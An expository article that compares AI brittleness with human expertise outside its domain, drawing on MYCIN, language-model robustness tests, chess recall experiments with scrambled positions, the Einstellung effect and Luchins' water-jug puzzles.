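# Human expertise outside its domain as a baseline for judging machine brittleness

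## What does it mean to call a person or a machine brittle?

A person or machine is brittle if their performance drops sharply when a task differs from the conditions in which they learned the skill, especially when the difference looks small. The word comes from materials science, where it describes materials that snap with little bending. In the 1980s, computer scientists began using it for programs that did as well as specialists on the problems their designers had foreseen but badly on problems just outside them. They now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Psychologists have spent decades testing skilled people on altered versions of familiar tasks, though they have mostly used other terms for brittleness.

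Babies with plenty of practice at crawling refuse to cross a gap in the floor that is too wide for them, but when they begin to walk, they tend to plunge over gaps of that kind. Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, cite this finding by the psychologist Karen Adolph as a case of skill that fails to carry over. Adolph's explanation is that infants' control of movement depends on their posture, so what they learned about gaps while crawling does not transfer to walking.

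In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a short list contained a given word. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, correctly answered that the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" does not contain "East". When the researchers swapped the last two suits, it got the same question wrong. The model is old by the standards of late 2026, but this is a clear example of brittleness because the order of a list doesn't affect what is in it.

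### Experts, domains and training distributions

An expert is a person whose performance in a domain is reliably far above that of ordinary practitioners. The domain is the set of tasks and conditions in which the person acquired the expertise and in which it holds. Measured results settle who qualifies as an expert in fields that have them, such as chess, and other fields have to rely on the judgment of peers. The edges of a domain can be hard to see. For example, a cardiologist who treats adults may be outside their domain when the patient is a newborn, even though they are still a heart specialist.

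Machine-learning researchers describe these limits in terms of data. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases from which a system or a person has learned. Frequency matters as well as range, since someone who has driven in snow twice has some experience of it, but not much. A case unlike those the learner has met is out of distribution. That term needs a separate definition for people, because they bring a lifetime of unrecorded experience to any test.

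*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains how a good test score can hide brittleness. Developers usually test a model on examples it has never seen, drawn at random from the same collection as its training examples. The score shows how well the model handles examples like those, but it is a poor guide to how the model will handle the other kinds of situations it is likely to meet in use.

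Lohn also points out that "brittle" implies both that a component works very well within some bounds and that it breaks readily outside them. Without the first, the word doesn't apply, so a student who fails both the ordinary exam and the altered one is unprepared, not brittle.

### Brittle compared with what?

A person or machine is brittle by comparison with something else, just as glass is brittle compared with steel. Writers on AI usually compare machines with people, but usually don't say so. McCarthy (1984) made the comparison explicit in an early use of the term, in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*. He called expert systems, programs that aim to embody a specialist's knowledge, brittle because they lacked the common sense that any ordinary person has. By brittle he meant that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned, and that they usually failed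 to recognise their own limitations.

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program for advising doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The user answered questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and MYCIN matched the answers against its rules to recommend antibiotics. In its intended use, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But when a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not illness or death. A physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

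This example measures MYCIN against two human standards. Inside its domain, MYCIN competed with specialists who had to answer in the same way. Outside it, the standard was what any doctor could be expected to know. Nobody tested the specialists on cases as far from their own training as cholera was from MYCIN's, so the example shows that the program failed, but not how an expert would have fared under a similar change.

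Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, took human flexibility as the model for a new project to give computers a very large store of general knowledge. They argued that when expert knowledge fails to apply, people draw on increasingly general knowledge: the facts in an encyclopedia, the things an encyclopedia would assume its reader already knew, and analogies with distant fields. A doctor who is stuck, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy in war and try to contain it. People fall back on general knowledge reluctantly because it is less powerful, but the programs lacked it altogether. This account is plausible, but its support was introspection and the recollections of inventors and mathematicians, and Lenat and colleagues conceded that it was difficult to present an example that did not look contrived.

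The same assumption appears on a university lecture slide titled *AI and Brittlenss* [sic], which reads "People aren't brittle." Woods (2018), an engineer who studies how hospitals, space agencies and other organisations cope with surprises, starts from a different view in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*. He defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries, and holds that every system has boundaries because resources are finite and conditions change. He also gives people much of the credit when a system holds up, since they are often the ones who see trouble coming and improvise around it.

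Deciding which of these pictures is right requires measurement. Lohn, who tested image-recognition networks on degraded photographs, said that determining how brittle the networks were relative to humans would require a large-scale human evaluation, which he had not carried out. He therefore lacked a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of specified people on a test also given to the machine.

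### Five questions about a failure

Two failures can both deserve the word "brittle" and have little else in common. It helps to ask five things about each.

To measure how far performance drops, a tester needs one score on the familiar version of a task and another on a changed version. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which 38 language models took a graduate economics exam, the models' accuracy was 55.2% on the control problems and 43.6% on problems with an added red herring, a detail that invites a wrong line of thought. A tester can't tell from two scores whether performance declines gradually or collapses, so the change has to be increased in steps, as Lohn did by blurring and darkening photographs at ten levels of severity.

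Whether a failure shows brittleness depends partly on how small a change caused it. Swapping two suits in a list is a surface change, which alters how the task looks but not the right answer. Letting the bishop in chess move like a knight is a deep change, because it alters the rules that determine the right move. A player's heavy loss under the new rule is therefore more excusable than a model's failure on the changed list. But the size of a change depends on who is judging it. An adult sees the same gap in the floor as before, while a baby who has just stood up has a new height, a new view and a new way of keeping balance.

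A third question is whether the performer notices that it is failing. When a user entered a bacterium that MYCIN had no record of, it displayed "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but alerted the doctor to a problem. With cholera, it gave a recommendation in the usual form, with no sign of trouble. Psychologists and computer scientists call the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy calibration. A well-calibrated performer becomes less confident as its answers get worse. Noticing a failure is most useful when there is a safe way to respond. A specialist can refer the patient to a colleague, but a car without a steering wheel, in Lohn's example, cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. It has to swerve or stay on course whether or not it has detected that the scene is unfamiliar.

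Brittleness also depends on recovery. A test that stops at the first wrong answer gives the same result for someone who would have adjusted within ten minutes and someone who would never have adjusted. Recovery is central to Woods's account. He calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch performance past the old boundary by bringing in new resources and priorities, as an emergency department does after an accident with mass casualties. Recovery can fail, he says, when organisations get stuck in outdated approaches and explain away evidence that conditions have changed. His example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which followed earlier signs of trouble.

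The last question is how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Lohn observes that nobody considers cars brittle just because any car will fail if someone drains the brake fluid, which is easy to do. Tests designed to find failures are a poor measure of how often they occur. Hergert and colleagues found an average accuracy of 98.6% across seven models, but they asked more than 60 million questions, so even a small error rate left hundreds of thousands of mistakes to study. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every variant. The second figure is more useful to someone who needs the same task done correctly every time. Neither figure estimates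 everyday error, because the researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly.

### Four grades of transfer

Psychologists have an older vocabulary for the size of a drop. Transfer is the effect of what someone learned on one task on their performance in another, and the transfer cost is the decrease in performance on moving from the practised task to the changed one. Thompson and colleagues, who studied players of the video game StarCraft 2 as the game changed, deliberately leave open what counts as the practised task and what counts as the new one, so the same terms fit a baby, a gamer or a surgeon. They distinguish four grades:

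- good transfer, in which performance holds steady or improves;
- partial transfer, in which it declines, but not to the level of a novice;
- non-transfer, in which it declines to the level of a novice;
- negative transfer, in which it declines below the level of a novice.

The scale compares an expert's performance on the changed task with a beginner's, whereas a transfer cost compares it with the expert's own earlier score. Negative transfer is the most striking grade because the earlier learning has done harm, leaving the expert worse at the task than someone who had never practised. To establish it, a researcher has to test novices on the changed task as well, since an expert's low score may only mean that the new task is harder for everyone.

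### Measuring a drop: an invented example

Suppose an expert birdwatcher identifies 90% of recorded songs from her home region, and a novice identifies 50%. Both then listen to the same species from another region, where the birds sing a different dialect. The expert then identifies 60% of the songs and the novice 45%.

| Measure | Expert | Novice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 30 points | 5 points | Expert loses six times as much |
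| Relative loss (share of the starting score) | 33% | 10% | Expert loses just over three times as much |
| Score on the changed task | 60% | 45% | Expert still leads, by 15 points |

The expert looks very brittle by absolute loss and rather less so by relative loss. She is still the better of the two by remaining lead, although her advantage has shrunk from 40 points to 15. This is partial transfer on the scale of Thompson and colleagues. A drop to 45% would have been non-transfer, and a drop to 35% would have been negative transfer.

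Absolute and relative loss at least agree here on who is more brittle, but they can disagree. If the novice had fallen to 30%, he would have lost 20 points, or 40% of his starting score, while the expert lost 30 points, or 33% of hers. The expert would be more brittle by absolute loss and the novice by relative loss, and the expert's lead would have shrunk from 40 points to 30.

Novices' scores also have less room to fall. If each recording came with two names to choose from, someone guessing would score about 50%, and the novice's small decline would not show how robust his knowledge was, because he had shown none on the test to begin with. The same caution applies when comparing a strong machine with a weak human group, or the reverse.

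*Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) takes the metaphor from materials literally. It calls a system's performance within its tolerance "hardness" and its performance outside that tolerance "ductility", and defines brittleness as hardness divided by ductility. With one score for each, the expert's brittleness is 90/60, or 1.5, and the novice's is 50/45, or about 1.1. This ratio is another form of relative loss, so the two measures always rank performers in the same order.

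Their formula for the overall value of a system is more useful. It weights the system's performance under each set of conditions by how likely the system is to meet them. If one recording in ten comes from the other region, the expert averages 87% and the novice 49.5%. If half of them do, the averages are 75% and 47.5%.

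## What is left of a chess master's skill when the pieces are scrambled?

A chess master can look at an unfamiliar position for about five seconds and then rebuild most of it from memory. If the same pieces are on random squares, most of this ability disappears. This is one of the best-known findings in the psychology of expertise. Chess suits such research because Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against one another, measure skill precisely. Strong amateurs (Class A players) have ratings between 1800 and 2000, and masters have at least 2200.

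### The recall experiment

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out what makes strong chess players strong. Masters did not seem to consider more moves than weaker players or look further ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. De Groot therefore tested what players take in at a glance. He showed them an unfamiliar position from a master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, took it away and asked them to set it up on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds. His weakest player, about as strong as a Class A player, barely reached 50%.

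To check whether masters simply have better memories, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a Class A player and a beginner on both real and random positions. Each player sat at an empty board, with the position set up on a second board to the left, behind a partition. The experimenters removed the partition for five seconds and then put it back, and the player rebuilt the position with no time limit. The real positions came from published games at about the 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces left. For the random ones, Chase and Simon took positions from games and moved the pieces to random squares.

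On real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On random positions, all three did worse than the beginner did on real ones, and the master had no advantage. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) later estimated from the published graph that, on random positions, the master averaged 2.0 pieces, the Class A player 2.5 and the beginner 3.0.

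The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters recalled. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable", and several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon then tried nine positions from master games, none in mid-exchange, and everyone improved. The master recalled 81% of the pieces, the Class A player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games within a second, but he was not just remembering particular games, because he recalled those four positions hardly better than the others (83% against 79%).

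### Chunks

Chase and Simon's explanation was that masters see the board in chunks, which are familiar patterns stored in memory and recognised as single units. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, but each item can be a chunk. A beginner who sees a king, a rook and three pawns in a corner has to remember five pieces, whereas a master remembers them as one chunk, the standard defensive formation of a castled king.

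Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as players put them down, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players tended to place a few pieces quickly, pause, and then place a few more. In a separate task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and they seldom took longer than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance. Chase and Simon therefore counted any longer pause as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a chunk often defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares or shared a colour and type, while pieces on either side of a boundary were related in these ways about as often as expected by chance. Most of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

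The master's chunks were larger than the beginner's at first, but he also recalled more of them, an average of 7.7 per middle-game position against the beginner's 5.3. If skill only made chunks larger, the two would have recalled the same number.

The often-quoted estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks comes from a computer simulation, also published in 1973. Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that recalled positions by matching them against stored patterns. It recalled positions better than the Class A player but not as well as the master. Extrapolating from its results, they estimated that a grandmaster would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. The usual figure of 50,000 is comparable to the number of words a college-educated person knows, but it's an order-of-magnitude estimate that nobody has confirmed by a direct count.

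### The advantage that survives

Stronger chess players tend to recall random positions better than weaker players, although textbooks went on to teach that experts lose their advantage completely when the material is random. Gobet and Simon checked the textbook claim against 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's study of three people. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in 600.

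The advantage is small, which is why experiments with few players usually missed it. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a Class A player and a master, recalled about one more piece from random positions and about five more from real ones. In the experiments where Gobet and Simon could check, masters didn't put more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, which suggests that the extra piece didn't come from guessing more often.

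The same thing happens outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, collected studies of how well programmers recalled shuffled lines of code, musicians shuffled notes, and taxi drivers random lists of streets. Experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the mean correlation between expertise and recall of random material was .41 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is probably too high, because studies that find weak effects are less likely to be published. Correcting for this bias lowered the figure to .29. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in recall associated with expertise, which is about 17% before the correction and 8% after it.

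The correlation was highest in music, at .69, followed by games at .42 and programming at .36. The estimates for sports and for a mixed group of other fields were too uncertain to rule out zero. Sala and Gobet suspect that the musicians' material was less random than the rest. In some of the music experiments, people had to recall only five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, which could be scrambled far less than 25 pieces on 64 squares.

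A chunk-based account predicts a small advantage of this kind. Scattering 25 pieces over a board will produce a few familiar patterns by chance, such as pawns side by side or a rook next to its queen. A player who knows more patterns can recognise more of these. In computer simulations, programs that had learned more chunks from real games also recalled more of the random positions.

The result is harder to explain if experts see a position only as a whole, or only through a general description such as the name of an opening and its plan, because a random board has no such whole and no opening leads to it. Experts may still perceive real positions this way, but they must also know many small patterns. Another possibility is that people with better working memory are more likely to become experts. Sala and Gobet doubt that this fully explains the result, because the experts in many of the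 studies were older than the novices and working memory declines with age, but they accept that it needs testing.

### Patterns and their places

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 50,000 chunks was far too many, because a master could store a pattern once and recognise it in either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this idea by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. They flipped the positions from top to bottom, which swapped White's and Black's sides, from left to right, or both ways. A flip preserves every attack and defence on the board. Unless a player can still castle, it also preserves the value of the position and of each mirrored move, so it is very nearly a pure surface change. If chunks held no information about colour or location, the flips would not have affected recall.

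Flipping the positions left to right reduced recall, but swapping White and Black made no reliable difference. Masters recalled 77.3% of the pieces in positions with left and right unchanged and 62.9% in flipped ones. Recall fell from 49.7% to 38.6% for players one class below master, and from 34.5% to 27.5% for Class A players. Kings usually castle on the right-hand side of the board as White sees it, so the flip moved most of them to an area where they stand in only about 8% of games. None of the players seemed to realise how the experimenters had changed the positions.

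Masters lost twice as many percentage points as Class A players, but each group lost about a fifth of its score, so the masters were no more brittle in relative terms. Gobet and Simon ran the same test on a program that stored every pattern with its exact location. The program lost 11.4 points on average, about as much as the players, who lost 10.3. They concluded that players store most patterns together with their locations and that 50,000 is not an excessive estimate of the number of patterns a master stores. They also accepted that masters have some general concepts, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

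Earlier experiments by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma point the same way. When he swapped two diagonally opposite quarters of a board, players recalled the unmoved quarters quite well but the moved ones even worse than random positions. He then built boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original corner. Players recalled these about as well as real positions, although the full positions had never occurred in a game and some were illegal. Recall depended more on familiar patterns being in their usual places than on whether the whole board made sense.

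### Templates

The original chunk theory couldn't explain how long the memories lasted. Five seconds of viewing is too short to learn new chunks, so a player would have to hold the position in short-term memory, where any distraction should erase it. In 1976 the psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even chess tasks, such as naming the pieces in a different position, didn't significantly reduce it. In other studies, players who saw several boards in a row could recall four or five of them with some accuracy.

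Gobet and Simon developed template theory to deal with these problems. A pattern that a player meets very often becomes a template, which has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary. A master who recognises a position from a common opening retrieves the core at once, then fills the slots with details such as the location of a knight or a whole chunk of pieces. Gobet estimates that filling a slot takes less than a second. A master can therefore remember most of a board as one template with a few corrections, and several boards as several templates.

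According to the theory, masters know several thousand templates and weaker players know few, because a template may take hours to learn. This helps explain why masters lose so much of their skill on random boards. Scrambling the pieces destroys nearly all the large patterns that only masters know, but leaves some of the small ones that many players know.

### Fully random boards

Researchers usually scramble a position by moving the pieces without changing which pieces are on the board. Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang pointed out in 1998 that a master might exploit this, for example by knowing that both queens are usually still on the board after 20 moves. They predicted that masters would lose their advantage entirely if the experimenter also chose the pieces at random.

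In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. Some of their boards had three black knights or broke the rule of one king per side. Each player saw five positions of each type for five seconds each. The table gives the average percentage of pieces that players put on the right squares.

| Players | Real positions | Same pieces, random squares | Random pieces, random squares |
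|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and players just below them (12) | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Moderate to strong club players (10) | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Weak club players (7) | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

The prediction was wrong, though not by much. The correlation between rating and recall on fully random boards was .34. After allowing for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a grandmaster would recall about one and a quarter more pieces than an average club player. They also looked for signs that stronger players were better with the computer mouse, tried harder or guessed more often, and found none.

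How brittle the grandmasters look depends on the measure. When the same pieces were placed on random squares, grandmasters lost 65 percentage points and weak club players lost 28, but the relative losses were much closer, at 78% and 69%. The grandmasters' lead shrank from 44 points to 6. The better evidence therefore shows partial transfer, though barely, whereas the textbook version of the finding, in which grandmasters drop to novice level, would be non-transfer.

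Gobet and Waters also tried randomising only a third of the pieces. Grandmasters' recall dropped to 28.1%, about four-fifths of the loss caused by full randomisation. A program based on template theory had scored 53.0% on such boards. One possible reason for the gap is that when a position looked abnormal, some players stopped trying to memorise the whole board and memorised one small area instead. If so, part of the drop came from a change of strategy, and their knowledge may have covered more of the board than their scores suggest.

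### Memory and play

These experiments tested memory for chess positions, not how well anyone plays. Masters train to choose good moves, and their memory for positions is a by-product. In the recall test, players see the board for only a few seconds, whereas in a game they can keep looking at it and calculate. A grandmaster who can't remember a scrambled position might still find a good move in it. The scores show that much of what masters see at a glance depends on familiar patterns, but testing their play requires having them choose moves, as in experiments that use chess problems with two solutions.

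Chess960 offers some evidence from real games. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, devised this variant in the 1990s to reward creativity over preparation. The pieces move as usual, but the back row starts in one of 960 arrangements, the same for both sides, so memorised openings are of little use.

The best players in ordinary chess also do very well at Chess960. The Chess.com article *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* describes a June 2025 rating list for the variant, which it calls Freestyle Chess. Magnus Carlsen led with 2909, followed by Hikaru Nakamura with 2818 and Fabiano Caruana with 2804, the same order as in the ordinary ratings. But Gukesh Dommaraju, the world champion at the time, was 26th, 21 places below his usual rank.

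This is weak evidence about transfer. A player's ratings in the two games come from separate lists, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much skill is lost in transfer. Only 65 points separated sixth place from 26th, so a small difference in results can move a player many places. A list of elite players also can't show whether club players stay in the same order when the pieces start on unusual squares. Better data may come soon, since FIDE, the world chess federation, is to give Chess960 an official rating, according to Hindustan Times' *Shuffle the back rank, keep the score* (2026). One small chess-playing network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) had a rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games but only 1539 in Chess960.

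## Can a familiar solution keep an expert from finding a better one?

Yes, and it happens to strong chess players in ordinary, unscrambled positions. A familiar solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one, even though the expert's experience is relevant to the problem. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a setting or an attitude. The English term is "mental set".

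### Luchins' water jugs

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles. People had to work out how to measure an exact amount of water using jugs of different sizes. They could fill and empty each jug as often as they liked, but always had to fill it to the top. These three puzzles come from DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*.

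| Puzzle | Jugs A, B and C | Target | Long method (B − A − C − C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | Fails (gives 18) |
| Two solutions | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| Short method only | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | Fails (gives 42) | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Luchins gave people five training puzzles that could all be solved by the same long method. In one, the solver gets 100 units by filling a 127-unit jug, then pouring off enough to fill a 21-unit jug once and a 3-unit jug twice. Luchins then gave them two puzzles that also had a shorter solution. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of them missed the shorter solution and used the long method. On a puzzle that only the short method solves, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that skipped the training.

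People who had practised did much worse than people who hadn't, which is negative transfer. But five puzzles are too little practice to make someone an expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether years of practice make the effect stronger or weaker.

### From jugs to chess

In 1990 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins' design for chess players. He used smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Twelve players solved four problems with smothered mate, then tried a fifth that it also solved but that had two shorter solutions. Ten missed both. Half the players then practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When they saw the fifth problem again, each group used the solution it had just practised and missed the other.

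In another of his experiments, six players solved problems that had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the better one only 11% of the time. A matched group of six saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and found the better solution 69% of the time.

The two players who avoided the effect on the fifth problem were a master and a grandmaster, which suggested that the best players might resist it. But most of the others were not very strong, and Saariluoma had asked for a checkmate as fast as possible, so they had little reason to look for a second one.

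### The smothered-mate experiment

Bilalić and colleagues tested stronger players, and they left out the training problems because every good player already knows smothered mate. In their main position, White can force it in five moves. The queen's check drives the king into the corner, and a knight gives two more checks. White then sacrifices the queen next to the king. Black's rook has to capture it, which blocks the king's last escape square, and the knight gives checkmate.

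White also has a checkmate in three moves. It starts with the same queen check, but the queen then moves to a square where it threatens checkmate in two places, and Black can't stop both. The control position differs only in the location of one black bishop, which now guards the square that the knight needs. Smothered mate therefore fails, but the three-move checkmate still works.

The researchers asked 34 experts to find the shortest way to win, thinking aloud and with no time limit. Anyone who settled for smothered mate then saw the control position. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the control position. The rating scale has a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 200 points, so a candidate master, rated between 2000 and 2200, is about three standard deviations above average.

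| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
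| Class C (8) | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect by comparing each group of experts, who had the familiar smothered mate available, with weaker players who did about as well without it. International masters found the better solution about as often (50%) as Class A players (63%), and masters (18%) about as often as Class B players (13%). No candidate masters or Class C players found it. In each comparison, the experts were rated three standard deviations, or 600 points, above the weaker players. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 3% of the points in a match.

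The consistency of this figure is partly luck, because the groups were so small. The matching rates of 50% and 63% represent three players out of six and five out of eight. The match at zero is weaker evidence still, since players who score zero might be close to finding the answer or far from it. The estimate also applies only to finding a particular checkmate, and doesn't imply that a master who has noticed smothered mate plays the rest of the game like a club player.

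All six grandmasters escaped the effect. They noticed smothered mate first, like everyone else, and then found the shorter mate after a median of seven more seconds. Their perfect record probably overstates how reliably grandmasters do this. On a curve the researchers fitted to all the experts' results, an average grandmaster had a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate, compared with 32% for an international master, 12% for a master and 1% for a candidate master.

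The players who failed had also looked for something shorter, for a median of eight or nine seconds, so the grandmasters didn't succeed by searching longer. But in the control position, candidate masters took two minutes on average to find the same mate. Some of them might have found it in the first position if they had kept looking, but they already had a forced win and no sign that they were missing anything. Part of the effect may therefore come from stopping early.

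Other experts greatly underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 players with an average rating of 2231 and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. The players guessed 86% of international masters (the true figure was 50%), 74% of masters (18%) and 59% of candidate masters (0%). One said "no Master would miss" it. The players had just seen the answer, which may have made it look easier than it was, but a teacher or supervisor judging someone else's mistake has usually seen the answer too.

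### Ordinary moves and opening plans

Smothered mate is unusually memorable, so Bilalić and colleagues ran a second experiment with more typical positions. They gave 36 new experts five minutes to find the best move in each of five positions. On the four harder positions, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Weaker players saw versions without the familiar move. Class A players found the best move 91% of the time, Class B players 66% and Class C players 47%. The gap was again about three standard deviations. Every expert who missed a best move found it once the familiar one was removed.

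Players sometimes saw the best move immediately, so the distraction never arose. The top group did so half the time, but candidate masters only 9% of the time. The top players also did better when they didn't see the move immediately. In the three positions where anyone saw it immediately, the top group later found it in 11 of the 12 remaining cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

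All the experts solved the fifth position, which was easier, but fewer than half of the Class C players did. The skill a player needs to escape the effect therefore depends on how hard the better solution is to find.

A third experiment tested whether players can get stuck on a familiar objection to a plan. The 12 participants specialised in one opening, and they all knew a standard plan for Black and knew that it fails if one white bishop is on a different square. They correctly used the plan in the first position and rejected it in the second, where the bishop was on that square. In the third, the bishop was still there, but a white knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters saw this, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those who failed had mentioned the plan and dismissed it.

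### Where the players looked

Players' reports couldn't explain why they missed the short mate, because they sincerely said they were looking for it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded eye movements in a separate study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*. One group of candidate masters saw the position with the smothered mate, and another saw the control position. As before, nobody in the first group found the short mate, and everyone in the second did.

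In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) compared squares that matter only for smothered mate with squares that matter only for the short mate. Players in the first group kept looking at the smothered-mate squares while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the short-mate squares. In the control position, players divided their attention evenly at first and turned to the important squares shortly before announcing the answer.

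When the researchers told the first group that the short mate had been there all along, some refused to believe it. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) quotes one player as saying, "It is a different problem; it must be."

The effect also persisted after the familiar solution was removed. Experts who had first seen the position with smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the control position, even though they had already studied almost the same board. Comparable experts who started with the control position took 37 seconds.

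Another laboratory found the same pattern of eye movements. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts (average rating 2223) and 17 unrated club players, whom they called novices. In one position, a familiar attacking move in one corner of the board was good, but a move elsewhere was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move, and they kept looking at the corner until they answered. The nine experts who found a better move gradually looked at that corner less. The players had up to three minutes and, across the experiment, spent more than 50 seconds per position looking at the area around the familiar move, so stopping early can't fully explain why some missed a better one.

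In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and most of the novices avoided it too. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that finding a flaw in the familiar move gave players a reason to keep looking. This explanation fits Luchins' puzzles less well, since most of his volunteers failed even when the long method gave the wrong amount. Experts can also fail when the familiar move is bad. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of candidate masters found the right move instead.

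Eye movements can't show whether players missed the short mate because they were looking in the wrong place, or looked there because they were still thinking about smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues favour the first explanation and propose that the same bias in attention lies behind many errors outside chess, including doctors' attachment to a first diagnosis. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray sometimes miss a second, but Sheridan and Reingold note that the cause is disputed. Researchers have since written clinical questions designed to induce a similar error in language models.

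### Baseball fans and word puzzles

The best-known evidence that knowledge makes people less flexible comes from a study of baseball knowledge. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) used the Remote Associates Task, in which people see three words and look for a fourth that forms a phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". In some of the puzzles, the first word suggested a wrong answer from baseball. The answer to "plate", "broken" and "shot" is "glass", but a baseball fan is likely to think of "home", which fits the first two words (home plate is where the batter stands) but not the third.

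Wiley's *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (1997) describes two such experiments. The first tested 24 psychology students, half of whom knew more about baseball than the rest. Each group solved 50% of the neutral puzzles. On the misleading puzzles, the students who knew less about baseball solved 40% and those who knew more solved 15%.

In the second experiment, with 40 people, some participants first did a memory task that made them think of the wrong answers. This reduced the less knowledgeable people's score on misleading puzzles from 46% to 32%, but it did not reliably lower the scores of the more knowledgeable people, who presumably had the wrong answers in mind already. A ten-minute break before a second attempt helped the people who knew less, while those who knew more improved more if they tried again immediately. Wiley's explanation is that an idea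 planted by the task fades during a break, whereas a baseball fan who reads "plate" again will think of baseball again.

Warning fans not to use their baseball knowledge didn't help either, but working with a novice might. In *When two heads are better than one expert*, Wiley and Jolly (2003) gave ten misleading puzzles to pairs of students. Pairs of one fan and one novice solved eight on average, while pairs of two fans or two novices solved about six. There were only seven pairs of each kind, and the mixed pairs' lead over pairs of fans could easily have been chance. The mixed pairs also beat the score that Wiley and Jolly predicted from people working alone, but the pairs had two minutes per puzzle, while people in the 1997 experiments had 30 seconds.

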